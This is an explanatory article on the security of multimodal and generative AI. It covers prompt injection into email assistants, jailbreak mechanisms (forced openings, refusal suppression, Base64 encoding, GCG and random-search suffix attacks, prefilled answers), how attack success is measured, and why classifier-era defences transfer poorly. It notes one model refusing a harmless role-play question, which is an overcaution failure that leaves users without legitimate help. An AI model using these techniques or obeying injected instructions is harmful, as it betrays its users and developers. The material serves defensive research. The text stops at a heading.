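# Security of multimodal and generative AI systems, and why defences built for earlier models cover them poorly

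## From classifiers to multimodal and generative models

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. The field developed around classifiers, which assign each input one of a fixed set of labels. Much of it now concerns generative models, which produce open-ended text, images, sound or video, and especially multimodal models, generative models that accept more than one kind of input.

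One example of an earlier model is a classifier that reads road signs from a car's camera. It takes one image of a fixed size and outputs one label, such as "stop" or "speed limit". An attacker can alter only the image, or the sign in front of the camera, and has the single goal of producing a wrong label. Anyone who looks at the sign can tell whether the label is wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists stop signs misread as speed limit signs among the well-known cases.

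An email assistant is a different sort of target from a classifier. A user might type "summarise my new mail and answer anything urgent" when one of the new messages is from a stranger and has a picture attached. The assistant processes the message and the picture, writes a summary, and sends a reply in the user's name. Its input comes from several people, most of them unknown to its developer. Its output can be any text, with no list of correct labels to check it against, and some of that text triggers actions.

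### The path of the email

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a long list of numbers (a vector), and computes everything else from those vectors.

An image cannot be split into words as text can, so a language model needs another way to take it as input. *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the usual design, which has three parts. An encoder E turns the image I into a sequence of vectors, X = E(I). A projector P maps these into the vector space that the language model uses for words, Z = P(X). The language model then processes Z together with the text.

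According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the image encoder in Google's Gemma 3 takes an image 896 pixels square and divides it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, giving a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 patches. Averaging neighbouring patches shrinks the grid to 16 by 16, leaving 256 vectors. A linear projection (in effect, multiplication by a matrix) then converts these vectors to the language model's width. The image therefore takes up about as much of the model's input as a 200-word message.

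From then on, the picture is more or less part of the text. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how the Qwen 2.5 VL models put the patch vectors into the context "like the embedding of any other token". The context is the whole sequence of tokens a model reads before it answers, whoever supplied them. Models usually process sound in a similar way, with a separate encoder. Not all models use this design. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) notes that some recent ones train the encoder from scratch along with the language model, or omit it.

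Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, write the context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message, and d is the data (retrieved documents, web pages, and the results of earlier actions). In the example, the stranger's email and picture both belong to d. Developers intend the model to obey s and u and to treat d only as material to work on, but all three arrive in one sequence, and nothing outside the model enforces the difference. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security problems of language model applications to this lack of separate channels. They compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

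The model answers by computing a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the context, and repeats, so the same input can produce a refusal one time and compliance the next. Some of the output is a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names a function and its arguments, such as "send email" with a recipient and a body. The surrounding program, not the model, recognises the format, runs the function, and puts the result back into the context. A system in which a model chooses actions and a program carries them out this way is an agent.

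### System prompts and safety training

Developers have two main ways to steer such a model. One is the system prompt, a set of instructions that an application's developer places in the context, usually before everything else. It describes the assistant's job and rules, and the developer can change it quickly.

Safety training changes the model itself. Pre-training on large amounts of internet text gives a model many abilities, including some that its developer doesn't want people to use. Developers then train it further on answers that people have written, which is called supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they also collect people's judgements about which of several answers is better, fit a second model to predict those judgements, and train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. This training teaches the model, among other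 things, to refuse certain requests. The underlying ability may well survive, and Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who try to recover it.

Training also teaches the model whose instructions take priority. In the vendor documents that Damianakis and Psounis summarise, the model trainer's hard rules come first, followed by the provider's system prompt, the application developer's instructions and the user's message. Web pages, uploaded files and tool results have no authority. The model has only a learned tendency to follow this ranking, and cleverly written text may overcome it, whereas an operating system can stop a program from writing to protected memory whatever the program contains.

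### Four kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) give the standard formal definition in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*. The attacker replaces an input X with X + δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, where ε limits the size of the change and p determines how that size is measured. For an image, p = ∞ means that no pixel value can change by more than ε, while p = 0 limits how many pixels can change. Within that limit, the attacker searches for the δ that maximises the model's error or brings its output closest to a chosen wrong answer.

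A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content the model processes, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or developer. The injection is direct when the attacker is the user, who types into the message box to override the developer's instructions, and indirect when a third party plants the instructions in other content the model will process.

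| Attack | Example | Who attacks | Who suffers | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Altered stop sign | Anyone who can change the input | People on the road | A wrong label |
| Jailbreak | Coaxing a chatbot into helping build a phishing site | The user | The people the site defrauds | A usable answer to a forbidden request |
| Direct prompt injection | Making a shop's support bot recommend a competitor | The user | The shop | Output that breaks the application's rules |
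| Indirect prompt injection | An email telling the assistant to forward private files | An outsider | The user | The forwarding itself |

The email case in the last row follows an example in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), where an outsider's instruction reaches an agent that is summarising an inbox. The victim has only asked for a summary. Deployed products have also been vulnerable to attacks of this sort. Damianakis and Psounis cite EchoLeak, a flaw that let attackers extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user clicking on anything.

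These categories overlap because they are defined by different features of an attack. "Adversarial example" describes how the attacker made the input and "jailbreak" describes what the attacker wants, so an imperceptibly altered picture that gets a model to answer a forbidden question is both. Damianakis and Psounis distinguish jailbreaks from injections in a similar way. A jailbreak targets the model's safety training, while an injection overrides somebody's instructions. A forbidden question put to a model with no system prompt can therefore be a jailbreak but not an injection.

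The literature does not use these terms consistently. Vassilev and colleagues class jailbreaks as a type of "direct prompting attack". *LocalAlign* (2026) reserves "prompt injection" for attacks by someone who controls only outside data, which excludes direct prompt injection. Two defences against "prompt injection" may therefore be designed for different attackers.

### NIST's taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues divide the field into predictive AI, which covers classifiers and similar models, and generative AI. They list three classes of attack on predictive AI: evasion, which uses adversarial examples and similar inputs; poisoning, which interferes with training; and privacy attacks, which extract information about the training data or the model. For generative AI, the main categories are supply-chain attacks (poisoned data and tampered models), direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt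 injection.

The taxonomy also sorts attacks by objective, and three objectives apply to both halves. An attack on availability denies other people timely use of the system. An attack on integrity makes the system perform badly in a way that suits the attacker. An attack on privacy obtains restricted information, whether training data, the model's weights, or documents the system can open. Generative AI has a fourth objective, misuse enablement, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the system's output.

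Misuse needs its own heading because a generative model can fail by giving a correct answer. An attack on a road-sign classifier makes it misread signs, so measuring correctness worked well enough for such systems. But a jailbroken chatbot may give an answer that is dangerous because it is accurate, and measuring correctness doesn't detect that failure.

Attackers' capabilities also change. For generative models, they include "resource control", the ability to modify documents or web pages that a model will take in while it runs. Indirect prompt injection requires only this ability. The stranger in the email example needs just the user's address, not an account with the assistant's provider or a copy of the model. A single injected message can serve several objectives, for example by leaking the user's files and falsifying the summary.

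### Threat models and access

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change. For the email assistant, the attacker might be an outsider who wants private files, can send messages, and has only a rough idea of the system prompt. A defence that works against this outsider may fail against an attacker who has the model's weights.

White-box attackers can see the model's weights and gradients. A gradient measures how a tiny change in each input number would affect the output, so it shows an attacker which pixels to change and in which direction. Black-box attackers can only send inputs and see outputs. Gray-box attackers have partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture but not its weights. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical and white-box attacks as a test against the worst case. They class adaptive attacks, which an attacker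 designs or optimises against the particular defence in place, as white-box.

White-box and black-box attacks are less separate than they look, because an attacker can develop an input with full access to a model whose weights are public and then try it on a closed one. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box, 4 gray-box and 9 a mixture. Images or video figure in 58 of the 65 studies and audio in 9, so there is comparatively little evidence on attacks through sound.

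### Attack success rate

Studies usually measure attacks by the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal. The rate depends heavily on which of these is counted. Dziemian (2026), which reports on a public competition to hijack 13 leading models, calculates rates over all of the more than 272,000 attempts. Many jailbreak studies count goals instead, and score a goal as reached if any one of many attempts succeeds.

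The two can differ enormously. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 392 attempts it is 98%. The figure of 392 comes from a jailbreak study that *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticises. The study reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a rival, but it drew 392 responses per request for its own method and kept the most promising, while drawing only one per request for the rival.

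Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without a jailbreak, repeating each 50 times with increased sampling randomness. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% on the same model. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the judges differed, but the small gap raises doubt about how much the jailbreak contributed.

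The formula assumes that every goal is equally hard, but real goals vary in difficulty. Suppose attacks on half of them succeed 2% of the time and attacks on the other half never do. The average is still 1%, but 100 attempts now reach only about 43% of the goals. Published success rates also rise more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong injection attacks on that model, since superseded, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula predicts 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), making 25 attempts at each of five malicious tasks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, where the formula predicts nearly 100%. Extrapolating from a single-attempt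 rate with the formula alone would therefore be a mistake, but it would be a worse one to treat the single-attempt rate as the risk when attackers can keep trying.

An attack's success rate also depends on the whole set-up, not just the model. VentureBeat cites Anthropic's February 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, in which injection attacks failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts.

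Finally, somebody or something has to decide what a success is. For a hijacked email assistant this can be easy, since either the files went out or they did not. For jailbreaks the judge is often another model, and it makes mistakes. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be

(true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α)).

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case where two systems both have a true failure rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The judge overcounts failures on one system and undercounts them on the other, so the first appears to fail 60% of the time and the second 46%.

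Crude judges can be even less reliable. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests had a success rate of 100% when the check only looked for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model graded the answers, and 42% in an informal manual review. People also disagree about whether a jailbreak succeeded. SecurityWeek reported a researcher's claim to have jailbroken Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from the model and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

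## Defences built for classifiers and the assumptions they rest on

Researchers spent about a decade trying to protect image classifiers before turning to language models. They found two defences, adversarial training and randomised smoothing, that work to a measurable degree but somewhat reduce accuracy. They also built many detectors to spot and reject adversarial examples, but these did much worse. All of this work depends on features of classification that a chatbot or an email assistant lacks.

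### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, θ, so that a loss L(θ, x, y) is small on average. The loss measures how badly the model does on an input x whose correct label is y. Adversarial training makes the loss small on attacked inputs instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the objective as

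min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

E is the average over the data, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. For images, S usually contains every δ that changes no colour value by more than ε.

The maximisation inside the brackets is an attack, and the minimisation outside is training against it. Mądry and colleagues carry out the attack with projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random permitted image x′ near x and repeats the step

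x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇L) ).

Each step uses the gradient of the loss, ∇L, to move every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction that increases the loss. If that takes the image outside the permitted range, Π moves it back inside. After several steps, the training software updates θ on the altered image, using the original label.

If the loss is small for every δ in S, no permitted change can fool the model. But PGD could miss the worst δ, and the model would then have trained against attacks that were too weak. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers, and the researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their best model for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of ten kinds of object, classified 46% of images correctly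 under their strongest attack.

### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training gives no proof about any particular image. The most anyone can say is that a certain attack failed to change the label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, offer a guarantee. Their method takes any classifier f, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, and outputs the label that f gives most often. If f gives that label with probability p, above one half, then no change shorter than

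R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the output. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared values. (A larger radius is available to anyone who also has a good upper bound on the runner-up's probability.)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64. This works because an attacker who shifts the image also shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it, but the old and new clouds overlap, so the leading label can lose only some of its votes. Cohen and colleagues prove that after a shift of length d, the label keeps a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). For d = 0.5 this lower bound is 61%, still a majority, and it falls to 50% when d equals R.

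A radius of 0.64 allows only a small change to each value when the change is spread across a whole image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Spread evenly, the change is 0.64/√150,528, or about 0.0017 per value, which is 0.42 of a step on a 0-to-255 brightness scale. An attacker who put the whole change into a single value could move it by 163 steps.

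On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 possible labels, Cohen and colleagues certified a correct answer for 49% of images at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1.0 and 12% at radius 3.0. More noise allows a larger radius but lowers accuracy on unaltered images, from 67% for the version used at radius 0.5 to 44% for the one used at radius 3.0. They must estimate p by sampling, so each certificate holds with high probability, not certainty. Still, the theorem assumes nothing about f, and theirs was the only certified method shown to be feasible on ImageNet at the time.

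### Why early detectors failed

A detector only has to notice that an image has been altered, which looks easier than labelling the altered image correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers and got past all of them.

One of the ten was a classifier with an extra label for adversarial images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks that Carlini and Wagner had designed against the undefended classifier. When they aimed the same attack at the defended classifier, the attack succeeded every time, with changes to the images only about 10% larger than before.

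A second detector was a separate network that judged whether an image was adversarial. Carlini and Wagner combined it with the classifier into a single function with one extra output, which is the largest whenever the detector flags the image. They attacked this function with their usual method and again succeeded every time. Only two of the ten detectors made tailored attacks appreciably harder, and only on simple datasets.

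The failures seem to have two causes. First, many detectors had learned to recognise the traces of particular attack methods, and Carlini and Wagner conclude that the properties people had thought intrinsic to adversarial examples are not. Second, a detector that is itself a neural network has gradients, which an attacker can use to evade it, just as with a classifier. The attacker needs a well-chosen loss function, and Carlini and Wagner warn that the obvious choice often makes a detector look much stronger than it is. This helps explain why so many weak defences passed their inventors' own tests.

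### Where bounded robustness stands now

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, rank published defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed group of four attacks. They lower a defence's score if somebody finds an attack that does better. These were the best listed results in spring 2026, where a change of 8/255 means 8 brightness levels per colour value:

| Dataset | Largest permitted change | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
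|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 labels) | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 labels) | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet (1,000 labels) | 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Adversarial training has clearly made classifiers more robust. Under the same attack, the accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier in RobustBench falls from 94.78% to zero, while an early adversarially trained model from Mądry and colleagues scores 44%. But the leading entry needed 300 million synthetic training images, and it still misclassifies more than a quarter of the test images, either without an attack or because of one, even though they are only 32 pixels square. No entry in the CIFAR-10 table is newer than 2024.

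The table also understates how much less accurate robust models are on unaltered images. The undefended network it lists for CIFAR-10 is much smaller than the best robust one and only slightly more accurate, whereas the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the listed models with ordinary ones. Where figures existed for the same architecture, the robust models were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate, depending on the dataset and the permitted change.

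Robustness to small pixel changes doesn't always carry over to other changes either. Croce and colleagues tried four classifiers on CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary one was right 74% of the time and the three adversarially trained ones between 22% and 39%. (Fog is an unfavourable case. Averaged over many kinds of corruption, adversarial training does help.)

### Four assumptions

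The classical work rests on four assumptions: each input has a correct label, the attacker can change the input only slightly, the loss is differentiable, and accuracy on a fixed test set measures the result. Not every method needs all four. Randomised smoothing, for example, needs no gradients. Two earlier examples show how well these assumptions hold for language models: the user who wants a chatbot's help with a phishing site, and the stranger who sends an email instructing an assistant to forward private files.

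The training objective contains y, the correct label, but a request for help with a phishing site has no such label, because a refusal can take thousands of forms and so can a harmless answer about web design. The email attack is easier to judge, but the assistant should forward files when its user asks it to. Whether the action is right therefore depends on who asked for it, which a label attached to the text alone can't capture.

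The limit on δ applies less well. Researchers chose it for images as a rough guarantee that a person would see the same thing before and after the attack. If an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, the label "dog" would be correct and there would be nothing to defend against. The chatbot's user, however, writes the whole message, so there is no original for the attack to stay close to, and a usable phishing kit is a failure however the user obtained it. Likewise, the stranger writes the whole email, and the assistant's user may never look at it. Even if an attacker could only add 20 tokens to a message, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would allow 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings.

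PGD depends on small steps, and text doesn't allow them. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but a word cannot become slightly different, so an attacker can use gradients only to guess which tokens to swap and must then test the guesses. For the jailbreak there is also no formula for "harmful answer" to differentiate, and attackers have used stand-ins such as the probability that the model opens with a phrase of agreement. The injection has a clearer goal, but the assistant may take several steps and call several tools before it sends anything, and the attacker often cannot observe what happens in between. Adversarial training is only as good as the attacks it trains on, so a weak search means weak training. (Images given to a multimodal model are an exception, because their pixels do have usable gradients.)

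A classifier's accuracy on a test set of 10,000 held-out images shows both how robust it is and how much the defence reduced its accuracy. A chatbot that refused every request would score perfectly on a list of forbidden requests but be useless, so testing its defence also means checking that it still does everything else people want, and nobody has a complete list of those things. Testing the email assistant requires a working mailbox, tools and believable tasks, which are expensive to build, and a realistic attacker will write a message that the test doesn't include.

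### Carrying the methods over to text

Several defences for language models clearly derive from the classical ones. Most of them respond to one kind of jailbreak, in which a computer search finds a string of characters, usually gibberish, that makes the model comply when the user adds it to the end of a forbidden request.

SmoothLLM adapts randomised smoothing to text. It makes several copies of the prompt, randomly alters a share of the characters in each, and runs the model on them. If most answers are refusals, it returns a refusal. Otherwise, it returns one of the answers that comply. The method relies on optimised attack strings being brittle, so that a few typos break them but leave the request readable.

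There is a guarantee, but it rests on an assumption about the attack: that the string stops working once at least k of its characters change. Let a be the chance that the random alterations change at least k characters of the string in one copy. The chance that a majority of N copies defeat the attack is then

the sum, over every t greater than N/2, of C(N, t) aᵗ (1 − a)ᴺ⁻ᵗ,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With 11 copies and a = 0.8, the defence works 98.8% of the time. With a = 0.4 it works only about 25% of the time, which is worse than using a single altered copy, because voting strengthens whichever outcome is more likely.

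Cohen and colleagues needed no such assumption about their classifier. SmoothLLM's assumption may be reasonable for gibberish, but a jailbreak that works through its meaning, such as a role-playing story, reads much the same with a few typos in it, as does an instruction in a stranger's email. For these attacks *a* may be close to zero, which would make the guarantee worthless.

Erase-and-check has a stronger claim to be a certified defence. It relies on a safety filter, a model that labels a prompt as harmful or harmless. In its simplest form, it runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d tokens, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. If an attacker appends at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the attack fails if the filter recognises that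 request on its own. With a filter that catches 95% of plain harmful requests, erase-and-check catches at least 95% of the same requests when any string of up to d tokens is appended.

This guarantee needs no assumption about how the attacker found the string. However, it covers only added tokens, and only up to d of them. It doesn't apply if the attacker rewords the request, splits it over several messages, or wraps it in a long story. A more general form handles tokens scattered through the prompt, but the number of versions grows very fast: with up to 5 added tokens in a 50-token prompt, the filter would have to run about 2.4 million times. False alarms increase as well. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, and its errors on the different versions were independent, then 21 checks would block 19% of harmless prompts. (Real errors overlap a good deal, so the actual figure should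 be lower.)

Erase-and-check also fits prompt injection poorly. Its guarantee depends on a filter trained to recognise harmful requests, and such a filter is unlikely to flag a polite instruction to forward a document, even with no adversarial text attached.

A perplexity filter is closer to the old detectors. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives the successive tokens probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is

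exp( −(1/n) Σ log pᵢ ).

A text whose tokens each have probability 1/20 has perplexity 20, and gibberish may score in the thousands. The filter computes perplexity over the whole prompt or over a sliding window and blocks anything above a threshold. If a user writes 180 ordinary tokens with perplexity 20 and appends 20 tokens with perplexity 5,000, the whole prompt scores about 35, which looks harmless, while a window over the end would score much higher.

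Such a filter detects unusual text, so serial numbers, computer code or a rare language may set it off, while a fluent jailbreak or an injected instruction in good English will not. It provides no certified guarantee, and an attacker who knows about it can search for strings that are both effective and fluent, much as Carlini and Wagner added the detector to their loss function.

A paraphrasing defence uses another model to rewrite the prompt before the main model reads it. An exact string of odd tokens is unlikely to survive, but a jailbreak that depends on meaning will survive a good paraphrase. A faithful paraphrase of the stranger's email would still contain the instruction to forward the files, and the rewriting model might itself follow an instruction in the prompt. Paraphrasing also spoils legitimate prompts whose exact wording matters, such as code or quotations. Like the perplexity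 filter, it provides no certificate.

### Have the problems become harder?

Nicholas Carlini, who helped break the ten detectors, also co-wrote a much broader criticism of the field. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that security problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate for language models than for classifiers.

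Deciding which attacks count is part of what makes definition difficult. If a user asks a chatbot to repeat a harmful passage and it does, the output is harmful but reveals no new weakness. Some researchers also let the attacker retrain the model or delete parts of it. That would be pointless with a classifier, since anyone who can retrain it can make it inaccurate. But it's a serious threat with a language model, because the attacker wants one piece of dangerous information and doesn't care if the model gets worse at everything else.

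Rando and colleagues contrast current defences with adversarial training and randomised smoothing, whose designers knew precisely what they were defending against. Developers of language models train against known attacks, disturb the model's internal representations during training, add external classifiers, or randomly alter the input. According to Rando and colleagues, none of these gives security that anyone can quantify in a well-defined way. That seems slightly too strong if erase-and-check counts, since its guarantee is exact, but the guarantee covers only a very small part of the problem, which rather supports their larger point.

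They also report that people still find stronger attacks on language models than automated methods do, although the study they cite for this dates from 2024. They see this as a step backwards from classifiers, where automated methods reliably found stronger attacks than people could. A defender who can't run a strong automatic search has no good way to estimate the worst case.

Evaluating defences is also difficult. When a language model judges whether an answer is harmful, a defence that filters outputs with a similar model can score almost perfectly, because the filter and the judge miss the same harmful answers. Companies also update their closed models without announcing it, so a result from one month may be impossible to reproduce the next. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) had raised a related concern by showing how easily a test could overestimate a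 recently proposed defence. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires* (2025) calls for splitting the field's aims into smaller problems that researchers can measure, reproduce and compare.

Rando and colleagues recommend something similar. The two good reasons they accept for a study are to expose a real security weakness and to advance scientific understanding. A study that exposes a weakness can be valuable even if it defines "harm" vaguely, as long as the danger is plain. For scientific work, they would prefer formal, limited problems like the bounded pixel changes studied in the past. They admit that these may also be hard, since the pixel problem is still unsolved.

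### Objections and replies

Rando and colleagues discuss several objections to their own position, including that the field looks worse only because it has moved on to real threats. Nobody believed that attackers would restrict themselves to changes of 8 brightness levels. Researchers could define equally artificial problems for text, such as jailbreaks with a prefix of fixed length, but have mostly chosen not to. This is a fair reply to the claim that the problem has become harder, since the old problem was never the real one. But it's still hard to tell whether this year's defence is better than last year's without some agreed limit on attacks.

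Another objection is that jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than adversarial examples. A classifier has to label some images "stop sign" and not others, whereas a chatbot must never explain how to make explosives, whatever the context. Rando and colleagues answer that a user can split a forbidden request into innocent-looking questions, and that the same knowledge can take many forms. They compare some newer defences, which look for signs of forbidden behaviour in the model's internal representations, to the detectors of 2017, which also looked promising until attackers targeted them. The objection is weaker still for prompt injection, because an action such as forwarding an email is sometimes what the user wants and so can't be banned outright.

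A more practical view is that layers of imperfect safeguards may lower the risk enough. Rando and colleagues agree that such systems have protected users, but they object that complicated, secret systems are hard for outsiders to test, and that secrecy has hidden serious weaknesses in other areas of security. A company deciding what to deploy now could reasonably accept both points and still want the layers, but it would have less reason to trust its own estimate of how well they work.

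Some people point out that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues concede that this may generally be true, a milder position than their subtitle suggests. They think progress is possible in the average case but see very little in the worst case. The injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 fit this distinction, since they rarely succeeded on a single attempt but usually did within a hundred.

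## How jailbreaks get past safety training

Safety training usually doesn't remove a model's forbidden knowledge, so a jailbreak only has to make the model more likely to use it. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two explanations of how prompts do this: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. They used each to design new attacks.

### Competing objectives

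Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions, and to refuse certain requests. These aims rarely conflict in ordinary use, but a user can write a prompt that makes them conflict.

The simplest example is a forced opening, where the user tells the model to begin its answer with a cheerful sentence of agreement. That instruction is harmless in itself, and training discourages models from refusing harmless instructions. Once written, the sentence becomes part of the context and makes a refusal an unlikely continuation, because people seldom agree to help and then immediately refuse. In another attack, refusal suppression, the user forbids words common in refusals, such as apologies. Role-play attacks often use similar tricks, giving the model long instructions to play a character who answers everything and to start its answer with the character's name.

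Wei and colleagues tried such attacks on 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. With no jailbreak, GPT-4 answered one request (3%). The forced opening worked for seven (22%), but for only two (6%) when they changed the opening to "Hello!". Refusal suppression worked for eight (25%), and for none when they reversed its rules and encouraged apologies. With so few requests, the size of the effect is uncertain, but the controls suggest that the content of the instructions matters, not just their oddity.

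Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training objective. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose method GPT-4 builds on, had an objective of roughly this form, which training tries to make as large as possible:

E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π₀) + γ E[ log π(z) ].

Here r(x, y) is the score that a model of human preferences gives answer y for prompt x. The KL term measures how far the model π has moved from π₀, its state before this stage of training, and the last term rewards it for predicting ordinary text z well. The weights β and γ keep the training from ruining the model's command of language, but they also mean that the training never optimises for refusal alone.

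### Mismatched generalisation

Pre-training includes far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model can have abilities that its safety training did not cover. One example is reading Base64, a standard way of writing any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Large models learned to read it from text on the internet, but their developers had probably not trained them to refuse harmful requests written in it. For the same reason, attacks should also work if they use ciphers, Morse code, rare languages, sensitive words split into pieces, or unusual output formats.

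Requests encoded in Base64 succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4 and 38% on Anthropic's Claude v1.3, but only 3% on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly failed to understand them. The stronger models' ability to read Base64 had made them vulnerable to a new kind of attack. Some role-play attacks, however, worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on GPT-4.

Attacks that combined several techniques succeeded most often. One that used a forced opening, refusal suppression, Base64 and restrictions on style and format worked for 94% of the requests on GPT-4. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks succeeded on each model. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) hypothesizes that techniques a model resists individually can succeed together, because the combination is further from anything in the model's safety training.

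Training against one family of attacks seems to help little against others. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, but other attacks still worked. It even refused a harmless question posed in the same role-play format. Wei and colleagues conclude that larger models alone won't solve the problem and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect; a filter that can't read Base64, for example, can't block a request written in it.

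Wei and colleagues could not see how the companies had trained their models, so their evidence for both explanations is indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still reported that researchers did not understand well enough why particular attacks work. Mismatched generalisation also comes close to restating that training failed to cover some input. Although it is a good guide to what an attacker might try, it is poor at predicting what will work on a given model.

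### Searching for a suffix

People wrote most early jailbreaks by hand. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, automated the work with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which produces the gibberish strings that SmoothLLM and perplexity filters try to stop. GCG starts from a forbidden request, a string of 20 placeholder tokens after it, and a target opening for the answer. It needs white-box access. The quantity it minimises is

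L = −log p(target | request + suffix),

where p is the probability that the model begins its answer with exactly the target. The target is a sentence that agrees to help and repeats the request. If it were only a word of agreement, the search might find a suffix that changes the subject, and the model would happily agree to something else.

At each step, GCG uses the gradient to estimate which 256 replacement tokens would lower the loss most at each of the 20 positions, giving 5,120 possible swaps. It picks 512 of them at random, runs the model on each, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. After 500 steps, it has tested 256,000 candidates.

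Zou and colleagues found suffixes that work for many requests by minimising the total loss over 25 of them, adding each new request only once the suffix worked on the earlier ones. One such suffix made Llama 2 7B Chat comply with 84 of 100 requests not used in the search. They also optimised suffixes on several open models at once and tried them on closed ones. GPT-3.5 complied with 87% of requests with at least one of the suffixes, GPT-4 with 47% and Claude 2 with 2%. The GPT models may have been more vulnerable because the open models included Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

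Random search needs less access to the model: only its output probabilities, which some companies disclosed to customers. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) start with a hand-written template, the request and a 25-token suffix. They change a few neighbouring suffix tokens at random and keep the change if it makes the answer more likely to begin with a word of agreement. They repeat this for up to 10,000 rounds.

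On Llama 2 7B Chat, the template alone failed on all 50 requests, and adding the search raised success to 50%. Starting the search on hard requests from a suffix that had worked on an easier one raised it to 100%. Anthropic's programming interface did not provide probabilities for Claude models, but it let customers write the start of the model's answer. The model had no chance to decline this forced opening, which also reached 100% success when combined with a suitable system prompt.

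### Attacker models and long conversations

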